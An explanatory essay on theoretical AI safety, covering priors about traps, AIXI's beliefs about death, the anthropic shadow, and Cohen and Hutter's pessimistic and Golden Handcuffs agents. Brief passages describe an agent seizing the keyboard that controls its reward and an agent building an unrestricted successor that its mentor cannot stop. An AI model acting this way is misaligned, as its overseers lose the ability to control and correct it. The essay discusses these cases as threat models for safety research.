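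But the dogmatic prior has serious drawbacks as a safeguard. The designer has to specify $\pi$ completely in advance, and the agent can't improve on it however much it learns, so in practice this is hardly different from simply running $\pi$. The caution also fails when the agent's prospects under $\pi$ are close to zero, for instance because its supervisors are about to switch off its rewards for good. The agent then "does not have much to lose", as Leike and Hutter put it, and supervisors may most need an agent to be careful when it is desperate. And since one harmless departure from $\pi$ refutes $\nu_\pi$, a single glitch would remove the safeguard without warning the people relying on it.

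### Should an agent start out optimistic about traps?

If a pessimistic prior can paralyse an agent and compulsory exploration can kill it, one might build in optimism instead. Researchers have debated this on an online AI safety forum. One side drew on delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns about dangers from a human adviser. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* lists this approach among the ideas of the researcher Vanessa Kosoy.

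The optimistic side argued that an agent with a simple prior easily falls into "Bayesian paranoia". The hypothesis that raising one's left arm leads to hell is quite simple, and an agent that takes it seriously will never raise that arm to test it. Since people manage to act sensibly in the real world, some optimism may be part of what we mean by rationality. One participant proposed adjusting a universal prior to give less weight to environments where the agent's own policy would do much worse than the best possible one. The agent would then mostly expect worlds that it can learn to handle. Another suggestion was that the world comes in layers, and a learner can learn enough in each layer to explore the next one safely, as humans learned that nuclear war would be a disaster without starting one.

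The critic replied that a prior adjusted in this way makes the agent expect a kind world for no particular reason. The critic thought it would be better to identify the features of our world that make traps avoidable: physical laws are the same everywhere, the effects of most actions fade with distance and time, small things often behave like large ones, and parents make their children's surroundings safe. The critic also doubted that an algorithm designed only for kind worlds would be safe in ours. Suppose an agent using Thompson sampling gives a 5 percent probability to the hypothesis that a nuclear war would be beneficial. It would then have a 5 percent chance of starting one in each learning period, so after 14 periods a war would be more likely than not. The other participant replied that an optimistic agent would discard that hypothesis early, because its initial policy of keeping the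 peace would be so bad if the hypothesis were true, but said this idea still had to be made precise.

The critic's argument is stronger on safety. Optimism of the first kind changes what the agent believes about an untried action without giving it any evidence, so if the action is a trap, the agent is more likely to take it. Regularities such as constant physical laws do provide evidence, because they let an agent draw conclusions about untried actions from the ones it has taken, and so they would weaken a pessimistic prior for a good reason. The dogmatic prior is immune to them only because $\nu_\pi$ makes departure fatal whatever else the agent learns about the world.

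The optimists also argued from history. Early experimenters with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions arguably knew too little physics to be sure they wouldn't destroy the world, and they went ahead without harm. But nobody would be here to look back on those experiments if one of them had destroyed the world.

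## An agent that takes its own survival as evidence of safety

Any agent that learns from its own history has the same blind spot as people looking back on those early experiments. A robot can record a battery fire and become more worried only if it survives the fire. If a hazard is always fatal, the agent's data can include safe exposures but never the catastrophe. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, worked out how this affects AIXI's beliefs.

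### Missing probability as a chance of death

AIXI's world-models are computer programs that give probabilities for the next percept (an observation and its reward). Some of these programs eventually get stuck, computing forever without producing another percept. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can identify all the programs that do this, so AIXI's prior has to include them.

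The probabilities that such a model gives to all possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call a model of this kind a semimeasure. For example, it might give 60 percent to a quiet shift and 39 percent to a shift with a warning light, which leaves 1 percent for no percept at all. Martin and colleagues interpret this shortfall as the chance that the agent dies:

$$L_\nu(H_t,a_t)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid H_t,a_t).$$

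Their reason is that a policy determines each action from a history that ends in a percept, so the agent can't act again if the next percept never comes. They also prove that, for a reward-maximising agent, dying this way has exactly the same value as falling into a trap that gives zero reward forever.

Death has a value of zero, so whether the agent avoids or seeks it depends on the range of rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 1, no outcome is worse than death. If a designer subtracts 1 from every reward, death becomes at least as good as any other outcome, and an agent that knows its environment will seek it whenever it can. With ordinary probabilities, subtracting a constant from every reward would not change the agent's behavior. Everything below assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

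One can also read the shortfall as ignorance about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death. The theorems about learning hold on either reading, but they describe the agent coming to expect death less only if the shortfall means death.

### Three theorems about survival

Theorem 9 covers safe environments, where no action can kill the agent. If the true environment is safe and computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step goes to zero with probability one. This again follows from merging, because AIXI's forecasts approach the true probabilities, which add up to 1.

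The other two theorems concern risky environments. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and construct a safe twin, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, by dividing the percept probabilities at each step by their sum. In the example above, 60 and 39 percent become 60.6 and 39.4 percent. The twin gives the same relative probabilities to everything the agent might see, but the agent can't die in it. Each time the agent survives a step, Bayes' rule gives

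$$\frac{W_{t+1}(\mu)}{W_{t+1}(\mu_{\text{norm}})}=\bigl(1-L_\mu(H_t,a_t)\bigr)\,\frac{W_t(\mu)}{W_t(\mu_{\text{norm}})}.$$

The factor in brackets is never more than 1, so the true environment can never gain weight relative to its safe twin (Theorem 10). Only the agent's death would be evidence for the true environment over the twin, and the agent makes no updates after it dies.

AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step goes to zero even in a risky environment (Theorem 11). The proof bounds the expected total of the squared differences between AIXI's forecasts and those of the safe twin by the finite quantity $\ln 2\cdot K(\mu_{\text{norm}})$, where $K(\mu_{\text{norm}})$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the twin. The differences must therefore shrink to zero.

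Martin and colleagues state this result with probability one in the true environment, which can be misleading. If every step carries a 1 percent risk of death, no agent lives forever, so a claim about the limit is true there only because no agent reaches it. The theorem is still informative because the proof's bound also holds in the safe twin. When the risk is constant, using the safe twin amounts to following only the agents that happen to survive. The theorem therefore describes what an agent would believe if it survived for a long time, which most agents don't.

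### A hazard of 1 percent per step

Suppose a real hazard has a 1 percent chance of killing the agent at each step. The agent starts out 99 percent sure of this and assigns 1 percent probability to there being no hazard. As with the battery defect, each step the agent survives multiplies its odds that the hazard exists by 0.99.

| Steps survived | Agent's belief in the hazard | Share of agents still alive |
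|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 100% |
| 69 | 98.0% | 50% |
| 300 | 82.9% | 4.9% |
| 458 | 49.8% | 1.0% |
| 700 | 8.0% | 0.09% |
| 916 | 1.0% | 0.01% |

After 916 steps, the agent puts its chance of dying at the next step at about one in 10,000, though the true chance is still one in 100. But only about one agent in 10,000 survives that long. Half die by step 69, when they are still about 98 percent sure that the hazard exists.

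False confidence is so rare because, if the hazard is real, the chance that the odds in its favour ever fall by a factor of $k$ is at most $1/k$. This bound holds because the likelihood ratio is a martingale, as in the proof of the Blackwell-Dubins theorem. To go from 99 to 1 in favour of the hazard to 99 to 1 against it, the odds have to fall by a factor of 9,801. A stronger prior makes the error even rarer. An agent that starts 99.99 percent sure of the hazard needs 1,374 steps to reach the same 1 percent belief, and only about one in a million survives that long.

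### The cliff

An agent's survival gives it no evidence about a risk it never takes. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can either take a safe action or jump off a cliff, which is certain to kill it. Because the agent never jumps, the true environment and one in which jumping is harmless predict its observations equally well, and the odds between them never change. The agent becomes sure that it will live forever, but it still believes that it would die if it jumped. To become sure that it was immortal, it would have to take deadly risks and survive them.

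But the risks an agent takes can change its fear of the ones it avoids. Suppose the path along the clifftop is crumbling, so that each step on it has a 1 percent chance of being fatal, and jumping is always fatal. The agent assigns 98 percent probability to this true account, 1 percent to a model in which the path is safe but jumping is fatal, and 1 percent to a model in which nothing can kill it. If it survives 916 steps, the true account has almost no probability left and the other two are equally likely. The agent's probability that jumping is harmless has risen from 1 percent to almost 50 percent, although it has never jumped or seen anyone jump.

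The weights of the two surviving models determine how far the agent's fear of jumping falls. To make this fear last, a designer should therefore give very little weight to the hypothesis that nothing can kill the agent. AIXI's prior doesn't allow that choice because it sets the weights by simplicity, and a world without death may well be simpler to describe than one where only the cliff is deadly.

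### When only the survivors are examined

If a company runs a million copies of the agent in the hazardous environment, about 100 will still be running after 916 steps. Each survivor will wrongly assign a 99 percent probability to there being no hazard. With 10,000 copies, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one survives that long, and with 50,000 the chance is over 99 percent. An inspector who examined only the survivors would find perfect safety records and little pessimism.

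The survivors may be reasoning correctly. Suppose the million agents go to different worlds, and 99 percent of those worlds are hazardous, as the agents' prior implies. After 916 steps, about 99 agents remain in the hazardous worlds and 10,000 in the safe ones. About 1 percent of the survivors are in danger, which matches the probability they assign to being in danger. Copies of one AI system doing the same job are more likely to share a single hazard, in which case the survivors are all wrong at the same time.

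The inspector's conclusion should depend on how they came to examine the agent. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) compares two ways to study ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. If a researcher sought them out because they were a hundred years old, the fact that none of them had a fatal heart attack is little or no evidence about the diet. If the researcher picked them at random when they were young and all ten reached a hundred, the same fact is good evidence.

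In the same way, an inspector who picks one copy before the run and then sees it survive 916 steps should lower the probability of the hazard from 99 to 1 percent. An inspector who learns only that at least one of 10,000 copies survived should lower it only to 98.4 percent, because that outcome had a 63 percent chance even if the hazard was real. An inspector who counts the deaths would detect a real hazard almost at once, since it would kill about 100 of the 10,000 copies at the first step.

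### The anthropic shadow

A surviving copy can't choose how it came to be examined, and it could never have observed its own death. Some philosophers and scientists have argued that survival is therefore no evidence of safety. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, made the case about threats to humanity such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Let $P$ be the probability that a catastrophe struck in some past period, and $Q$ the probability that humanity would survive it. Given that people exist now, the probability that it struck is

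$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}.$$

With $P=0.5$ and $Q=0.1$, this is one in eleven. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the real probability of such an event is 5.5 times what people would infer from the past. The factor grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero. For events that would certainly wipe out humanity, they think "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

Ćirković and colleagues apply this to particle colliders. In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that colliders were safe because cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth and the Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without causing a disaster. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this record is not reassuring, because nobody could have been around to observe any other outcome. They prefer the method in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), where Tegmark and Bostrom reason that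 if cosmic catastrophes were very frequent, almost all civilisations would have arisen much earlier than ours. Tegmark and Bostrom infer from planet formation dates that such events sterilise a habitable planet at most about once per billion years.

For the agent in the table, every catastrophe has $Q=0$. If the shadow argument is right, the agent's 916 survived steps are no evidence, and it should still be 99 percent sure that the hazard exists. A designer could make an agent reason this way by having it treat its own survival as given. Both hypotheses would then predict survival with probability one, so the likelihood ratio would stay at 1 and Theorem 11 would no longer apply. Built-in pessimism about purely fatal hazards would be permanent, even in a world without such hazards.

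### The case against the shadow

Thomas rejects the argument because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have. Whether they could have had different evidence doesn't matter in itself. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth after a long history without a fatal eruption, and Jill, who has been following events from Mars. Jill would have existed even if an eruption had ended life on Earth, so she can treat Earth's survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack can know everything that Jill knows. The only relevant difference between them is who they are, which has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt, so he should agree with her. The inspector who picked one copy of the agent before the run is in Jill's position, so that copy should also lower its belief in the hazard to 1 percent.

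Thomas argues that the factor of 5.5 applies only if Jack already knows the chance of an eruption. If he knew it was one half per period, he should expect to find eruptions in only about one past period in eleven, because histories with few eruptions are more likely to leave survivors. But Jack has to infer the chance from the record. Suppose the record shows one eruption in eleven periods, and each eruption had a 90 percent chance of ending all life. The fact that anyone survived favours an eruption rate of one in eleven, the observed frequency, over a rate of one half by about 281 to 1. Given survival, finding one eruption favours the higher rate by 3.9 to 1. Together, the evidence favours the lower rate by 72 to 1. Thomas argues that Ćirković and colleagues count the second piece of evidence but leave out the first.

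Part of the dispute is about how people should reason about their place among all observers. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random observer in your world. Under the self-indication assumption, you also give more weight in advance to worlds with more observers. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* tests both on the Cold War. Suppose the chance that such a conflict would cause extinction is either 99 or 10 percent, with each equally likely at the start. For someone living after the conflict, the odds are 90 to 1 in favour of the lower risk under both assumptions.

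The two assumptions give the same result in this example because every world that still has people after the conflict has the same total population. If these populations differed, the assumptions could give different results. Thomas's answer is to match beliefs to known chances in ordinary cases and not worry much about what someone who didn't know who they were should think. He acknowledges that this is controversial.

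Thomas has the better argument for the agent in the table, and a designer can reach the same conclusion without settling the dispute about observers. Suppose the designer shares the agent's prior and has to decide in advance what the agent should do at step 917. The instruction matters only if the agent is still alive then. The probability that the hazard is real and the agent is alive is about 0.0001, while the probability that there is no hazard and the agent is alive is 0.01. The designer should therefore assume odds of about 100 to 1 that there is no hazard, as the surviving agent does. An agent told to ignore its survival as evidence would be needlessly cautious in about 99 percent of the cases where the instruction applied.

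Surviving 916 easy steps is much weaker evidence of safety if the hazard kills only under rare conditions, just as the safety monitor fails only in fog. The agent would learn more from a log of what happened to other copies in the same environment. One death from the hazard in that log would raise its belief that the hazard exists from 1 percent to certainty.

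## Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

An agent that never jumps off a cliff can continue to treat jumping as dangerous, because a model in which the jump is fatal predicts everything else just as well as one in which it is harmless. In 2020, Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that uses this effect to protect against dangers nobody has listed. It gives a little weight to models in which a sufficiently simple event that has never happened would be disastrous, and its decision rule lets even a tiny weight stop it from acting. They proved that this caution can last for the agent's whole life, with a probability the designer sets in advance.

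### How the agent chooses an action

At each step, the agent selects world-models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$. A policy's pessimistic value is the lowest value that any of the selected models predicts for it, and the agent picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

Suppose the warehouse robot can reach the loading dock only by its usual route or by the untried ramp, and it has four world-models.

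| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of usual route | Value of ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ramp is sound and fast | 60% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The ramp is sound but slower | 30% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The ramp collapses | 9% | 0.6 | 0 |
| The floor on the usual route collapses | 1% | 0 | 0.9 |

A robot that maximised expected reward would take the ramp, which is worth 0.79 on average against 0.59 for the usual route. With $\beta=0.95$, the pessimistic robot keeps the first three models. The worst case among them is 0.6 on the usual route and 0 on the ramp, so it takes the usual route.

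Next, the robot decides whether to act or to let its mentor choose the action. It also has a set of mentor-models, which are policies the mentor might be following, and it updates their weights whenever the mentor acts. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random according to their posterior weights and calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. If this value exceeds the robot's own pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, the robot defers. Suppose it draws the first world-model and a mentor who uses the ramp, for a value of 0.9 against its own 0.6. If the random amount is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the robot defers with a probability of 15 percent. If the mentor then drives it down the ramp safely, the collapse model loses its weight, and the robot has learned about the ramp without choosing to try it itself.

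The agent also defers whenever every policy has a pessimistic value of zero. With $\beta=0.995$, the robot would keep all four models, so both routes would have a worst case of zero and it would ask the mentor. To stop this from happening forever, Cohen and Hutter require the real rewards to stay above some small positive number, though the agent still considers zero reward possible.

### Matching the mentor

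Two results describe the agent's performance in the long run. They assume that the true world-model and the mentor's true policy are both among those the agent considers. Corollary 6 is that, with probability one,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\Bigl[V^{\pi^\beta}_{\mu}(H_t)-V^{\pi^m}_{\mu}(H_t)\Bigr]\ge 0,$$

where $\mu$ is the true environment, $\pi^\beta$ is the pessimistic policy and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's. In other words, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. Corollary 7 is that the probability of deferring goes to zero.

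To see why, suppose the mentor's policy would keep earning more than the agent's own. The true world-model and the true mentor-model never lose all their weight, so the agent keeps sampling both at once and deferring to the mentor. It observes the results of the mentor's choices each time, until every model it keeps predicts them correctly. The pessimistic value of copying the mentor then rises to its real value. Since the agent picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value, it must now do at least as well as the mentor on its own, and it has little reason to defer.

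The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, though heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only one half. Whatever $\beta$ is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whereas a pure imitator would keep flipping the coin.

Neither of these guarantees comes with a rate, so the agent might need a very long time to catch up. Plaut and colleagues also point out that an agent already stuck in a trap can satisfy results of this kind, just as it can satisfy asymptotic optimality. Protection against traps therefore has to come from the safety theorem.

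### The safety theorem

Cohen and Hutter define an event $E$ as a set of histories that each end in an action. The event happens when the latest action, by either the agent or the mentor, completes one of those histories. It could be "the robot has just driven onto the ramp" or, in an example Cohen gave, "everyone is probably about to be dead". Theorem 11 limits the probability that the agent will ever be the first to make $E$ happen.

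First, take the true environment $\mu$ and construct a twin, $\mu_E$, that behaves in exactly the same way until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until $E$ happens, the two predict every observation equally well, so Bayes' rule always multiplies their weights by the same factor. If $c_E$ is the ratio of their prior weights, then

$$W_t(\mu_E)=c_E\,W_t(\mu)$$

for as long as $E$ has not happened.

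Second, the agent keeps the twin whenever the twin's weight is above $1-\beta$, because the models it leaves out have a total weight of less than $1-\beta$.

Third, while the twin is in the set, the agent won't cause $E$. Any policy whose next action would cause $E$ has a pessimistic value of zero, because the twin predicts only zero reward afterwards. The agent prefers any policy with a positive pessimistic value, and defers to the mentor if there is none.

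So the caution can fail only if the twin's weight drops to $1-\beta$ or less, which requires the true model's weight to drop to $(1-\beta)/c_E$. The last step is to show that such a large drop is unlikely.

This follows from Doob's inequality, which also shows that false confidence is rare among agents facing a fatal hazard. If a martingale, such as a gambler's money in a fair game, can't fall below zero, the probability that it ever reaches $c$ times its starting value is at most $1/c$. A gambler who starts with £1, makes only fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a 1 percent chance of ever holding £100. If the chance were 2 percent, a gambler who planned to stop at £100 would end up with at least £2 on average, but fair bets can't raise the average above the starting £1.

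When the data come from the true environment, the martingale is $1/W_t(\mu)$, the reciprocal of the true model's weight. Suppose an agent gives 50 percent weight to the true model, in which a lamp is equally likely to turn green or red, and 50 percent to a rival in which it turns green nine times in ten. If the lamp turns green, the true model's weight falls to 35.7 percent, whose reciprocal is 2.8. If it turns red, the weight rises to 83.3 percent, whose reciprocal is 1.2. The two colors are equally likely, so the expected reciprocal is 2, the same as before the observation. The expected reciprocal also stays the same with any number of models and whatever actions the agent takes.

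Let $w$ be the true model's prior weight. For its weight to fall from $w$ to $(1-\beta)/c_E$, the reciprocal has to grow by a factor of $c_E w/(1-\beta)$. By Doob's inequality,

$$P(\text{the agent ever causes } E \text{ for the first time})\;\le\;\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w}.$$

The bound covers the agent's whole life and does not depend on how many uneventful steps it has taken. Nobody has to tell the agent what $E$ is, and the mentor need not be able to recognise $E$, as long as the mentor doesn't cause it.

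### How pessimistic the agent has to be

Suppose the true model has a prior weight of 0.1 and the twin has a hundredth of that, so $c_E=0.01$. To keep the chance of failure to 1 percent, the designer needs $1-\beta=0.01\times0.01\times0.1$, or $\beta=0.99999$. The twin then starts at 0.001, which is a hundred times the cut-off. The caution can fail only if the true model's weight falls to a hundredth of its starting value.

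Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose all the actions at first, which would raise the true model's weight before the agent acts for itself. If that weight reaches 0.9, $\beta=0.99991$ is enough. The ratio $c_E$ stays at 0.01 during this training, provided the mentor doesn't cause $E$. But the twins limit how far training can raise the true model's weight, because they gain weight along with it. If the twins for all the events that haven't happened have a combined weight of half the true model's, the true model's weight can never exceed two thirds.

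If the prior weights models by program length, as AIXI's does, each extra bit needed to describe $E$ halves $c_E$, and $1-\beta$ must halve too.

| Prior weight of the truth | $c_E$ | $\beta$ for a 1% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.99991 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99999 |
| 0.1 | 0.01, then ten more bits | 0.99999999 |

If describing the event takes 1,000 bits, $1-\beta$ has to be about $10^{-304}$. Describing a real catastrophe might take fewer bits than one would expect, because the count includes only what must be added to the true model's program. If that program already represents people, "everyone is about to die" may be a short addition.

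The same value of $\beta$ protects against many events at once. In the first example, all the twins with $c_E$ of at least 0.01 stay in the set unless the true model's weight falls a hundredfold, so the 1 percent covers all of these events together. There are at most 900 of them, because each twin has a weight of at least 0.001 and the weights of all models except the true one total only 0.9.

The same twin would barely protect an agent that maximised expected reward. Suppose the twin has a weight of 0.001, $E$ is harmless in every other model, and the agent expects a value of 0.5 if it avoids $E$. It would cause $E$ if the other models put the value of doing so above 0.5005. The pessimistic agent with $\beta=0.99999$ would refuse even if the other models predicted the maximum value of 1. A weight of 0.1 percent on the feared model is enough to restrain the pessimistic agent, whereas the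 dogmatic prior could restrain an expected-reward agent only by giving that model 99 percent.

### Why accurate forecasts leave the fear intact

Cohen and Hutter's Lemma 3 seems to contradict all this. It shows that every model the agent keeps eventually merges with the truth, in the sense that, with probability one, the largest total variation distance between the truth and any kept model goes to zero. This is stronger than the Blackwell-Dubins theorem, which shows that the agent's overall forecast merges with the truth, because it applies to each kept model separately. It might therefore seem to remove a model in which $E$ is a catastrophe.

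The proof starts from Hutter's earlier result that each model either merges with the truth or loses all its posterior weight. Cohen and Hutter add that the limits of these weights sum to one, so weight can't keep shifting to ever less probable models. The models the agent keeps therefore eventually all come from a finite group that doesn't lose its weight, and every model in that group merges with the truth.

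But the twin $\mu_E$ can merge with the truth and still contain the catastrophe. The lemma concerns forecasts of what will happen under the agent's own policy, which includes occasionally deferring to the mentor. Under that policy, the twin and the truth can differ only if $E$ happens. If neither the agent nor the mentor ever causes $E$, the distance between the twin's forecasts and the true ones is zero from the first day. The twin and the truth then differ only about what would follow an action that neither the agent nor the mentor will take.

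If instead there were a lasting chance that the mentor would cause $E$, the twin's forecasts would differ from the true probabilities. The lemma then implies that this chance fades, or $E$ happens and proves the twin wrong, or the twin drops out of the set. As long as $E$ has not happened, the agent can learn to forecast its own future very well while staying as pessimistic about $E$ as it was at the start.

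### Where the caution can lapse

The theorem leaves a small chance that a run of misleading observations pushes the true model's weight below the cut-off. The true model and its twin would then both drop out of the set. They would regain their weight once the observations became typical again, but by then the agent might have caused $E$. Its supervisors might see no warning in its earlier behaviour.

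The theorem probably overstates this risk, because wrong models have twins too. Suppose the true model has fallen to 0.1 percent because a wrong model has risen to 99 percent. With a prior based on program length, the ratio of a twin's probability to its original's is roughly the same for both models, so the wrong model's twin holds about 1 percent, far above the cut-off. That twin also predicts zero reward after $E$, so the agent still refuses. The agent would lose its caution only if the posterior were spread over so many models that no single twin reached the cut-off. This is an inference from the design, and Cohen and Hutter's bound does not account for it.

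A more basic limit is computing time. Building the twin requires a program that checks after every action whether $E$ has happened. If the agent considers only models that run within some time limit, and checking for $E$ takes longer, the twin isn't among its models and the theorem doesn't apply. The designer therefore has to choose a class of models large enough to include ones that can detect the catastrophes that matter.

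Delayed harm makes this limit more serious. Suppose the robot mixes two chemicals that will release a deadly gas 1,000 steps later, and $E$ is the release. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards from that point on make up only about 0.004 percent of the value of its plan, so the twin gives it hardly any reason not to mix them. Every policy has a worst case of zero only at the last step, when any action would complete $E$. The agent then defers to the mentor, who can't prevent the release. The theorem's condition still holds, since the agent didn't choose the final action. In the post announcing Cohen and Hutter's design, Cohen noted that "taking an action that will probably cause $E$ eventually" is itself an event, so the theorem can cover it too. But recognising such an action may take much more computation than recognising $E$.

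The theorem also requires the true environment to be among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter regard this assumption as harmless if the agent considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, but no computer could run that agent exactly. If the true environment is missing, the approximate models still have twins, and a better model with its own twin may replace a refuted one. The agent might well stay cautious, but Doob's inequality no longer limits the chance of failure.

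### After the mentor has done it once

The protection also ends for any event that the mentor causes. If the mentor drives the robot down the ramp for the first time, the twin predicts zero reward from then on, so the first positive reward refutes it.

Cohen and Hutter don't discuss whether the agent stays cautious about later trips down the ramp, but one can work it out from their proof. After the first trip, "the robot drives down the ramp for the second time" is a separate event that has never happened. Its twin matches the truth through the first trip and predicts zero reward only after the second. The mentor's first trip is therefore no evidence against that twin, and its weight relative to the truth doesn't change. The same is true for every later trip. A model that already checks for $E$ at every step needs hardly any extra time to count how often $E$ has happened.

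The twins for later trips start with less weight, because their programs have to include the number of the trip. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use a code in which the number $n$ takes about $\log_2 n+2\log_2\log_2(n+1)$ bits. With that code, and ignoring constant factors, the $n$th twin has a weight of

$$\frac{1}{n\,\bigl(\log_2(n+1)\bigr)^2}$$

relative to the first. That is about one fifth for the second occurrence and one 120th for the tenth. The table continues the example with $w=0.1$ and $c_E=0.01$.

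| Occurrence of $E$ | Limit on the chance that the agent causes it, with $\beta=0.99999$ | $\beta$ needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.99999 |
| Second | 5% | 0.999998 |
| Tenth | None | 0.99999992 |

So one demonstration doesn't free the agent to repeat $E$, but the guarantee weakens with each repetition and is gone by the tenth. The decline may not be smooth. A number such as 1,024 has a shorter description than most numbers of its size, so the agent could be warier of the 1,024th trip than of the 1,023rd.

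This gradual loss of caution also lets the agent match its mentor. If the mentor earns rewards by using the ramp every day, an agent that stayed pessimistic about every new trip could never do as well. But the design can't distinguish a useful habit from a dangerous one that hasn't done harm yet. If the mentor takes the same small risk every day and is lucky, the agent will eventually take it too.

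### Is an agent this cautious useful?

In the announcement, Cohen conceded that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act and is almost certainly less likely to outperform a human. Cohen didn't know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough to trust. The exact design is also far too slow to run, and any shortcut that made it practical might remove the safety guarantee.

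AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's main objection to Cohen and Hutter's design concerned its usefulness. Shah compared it to impact measures, which penalise an agent for having large effects on the world. Both approaches try to prevent catastrophes without telling the agent what people value. Shah doubted that any such method could be safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and also useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. If $\beta$ is high enough for safety, the agent might always defer to its mentor. Corollary 7 rules this out for any fixed $\beta$ below 1, but it gives no rate, so the agent could still defer for longer than anyone would be willing to wait. Shah still thought people underrated the idea that preventing extreme actions in new situations might be enough to avoid the worst outcomes.

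In an informal reply, Cohen and Hutter say they expect a 99 percent pessimistic agent to act on a pattern roughly when the evidence makes it 99 percent certain that the pattern is real. People often overlook such patterns, so the agent could beat a human mentor by exploiting them.

Cohen also argues that moderate pessimism could prevent an important kind of failure. Suppose an agent has two explanations for its rewards: they depend on how satisfied its operators are, or on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An agent that gave enough weight to the second explanation might take control of the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that keeps both explanations would see that taking control does badly under the first, so it would do what pleases the operators. Cohen thinks preventing this failure needs a much lower $\beta$ than the theorem does, though Cohen and Hutter treat the argument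 only as motivation.

Shah's objection still stands, because the argument that the agent is useful assumes a lower level of pessimism than the safety theorem needs. With $\beta=0.99$, $w=0.1$ and $c_E=0.01$, the theorem's upper limit on the probability of failure is 10, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. With $\beta=0.99999$, any model with a weight above one in 100,000 can block a plan, so the agent will act on far fewer patterns.

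The agent's caution also applies to harmful and useful events alike. The theorem covers every simple event without a precedent, including the first delivery to a new customer and the first use of a better tool. It is much less effective at ruling out a catastrophe with a very long description than a simple improvement. Raising $\beta$ to prevent the catastrophe will also prevent more improvements.

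### Later designs by Cohen and others

Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda later extended the rule of keeping only the most probable models to imitation in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The learner applies the rule to models of the policy of the person it is imitating, the demonstrator, and asks that person for help when uncertain. *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) summarises the result, which is that a limit on the probability of an event when the demonstrator acts implies a limit when the imitator acts.

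This kind of pessimism may also matter for language models. Developers often train them to earn rewards while penalising them for straying too far from a base model that predicts what people would write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show in theory that this penalty can fail to control an advanced agent when the base model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy. Their experiment with a language model suggests the problem could arise in practice. They propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

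The most direct successor is Ebtekar and Cohen's 2026 agent, which drops the worst-case rule and maximises expected reward. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$, for some large $L$. Once it is getting high rewards, trying something new could, under its prior, gain it little but lose it a lot, hence the name "Golden Handcuffs". It hands control to a mentor whenever the best value it can expect is $-1$ or less, and also at random times, which become less frequent.

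If the agent gives probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ forever, its expected value is at most $1-(L+1)p$. It therefore hands over control whenever $p$ is at least $2/(L+1)$, which is about 0.2 percent when $L=1{,}000$.

This design has a stronger guarantee. Ebtekar and Cohen pair every program that fits the history with programs that watch for a particular moment and then set the reward to $-L$ forever. Wrong models take part in this pairing as well as the true one, so the fear doesn't depend on the true model's weight. If

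$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises $E$ and $C$ is a constant, the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does. There is no 1 percent chance of failure. For the $n$th occurrence, the required $L$ grows in proportion to $n(\log_2(n+1))^2$, the same factor by which the 2020 agent's caution declines.

Each extra bit in the description of $E$ now doubles $L$, and with it the limit on how often the agent may have to stop for safety. The expected number of such steps is at most

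$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac1w,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $L=1{,}000$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $w=0.1$, this is about 230,000 steps over the agent's whole life. The total is finite because the agent's fear of bad rewards on its present course fades, like the robot's fear of battery fires. Ebtekar and Cohen also prove a rate for performance. By step $T$, the agent has fallen clearly short of its best mentor on only about $T^{2/3}$ steps, apart from slowly growing factors.

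The usefulness problem remains. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may be unable to reach any result that requires more skill than its mentors have. The agent is also impossible to compute exactly. It might also build a successor without its restrictions, and a mentor who later took control of the original agent might be unable to stop that successor.

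### Asking for help without a pessimistic prior

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) also get lasting caution, but from a rule about familiarity instead of a prior over worlds. They first prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking fraction of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor is perfectly safe. They therefore assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, and that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn.

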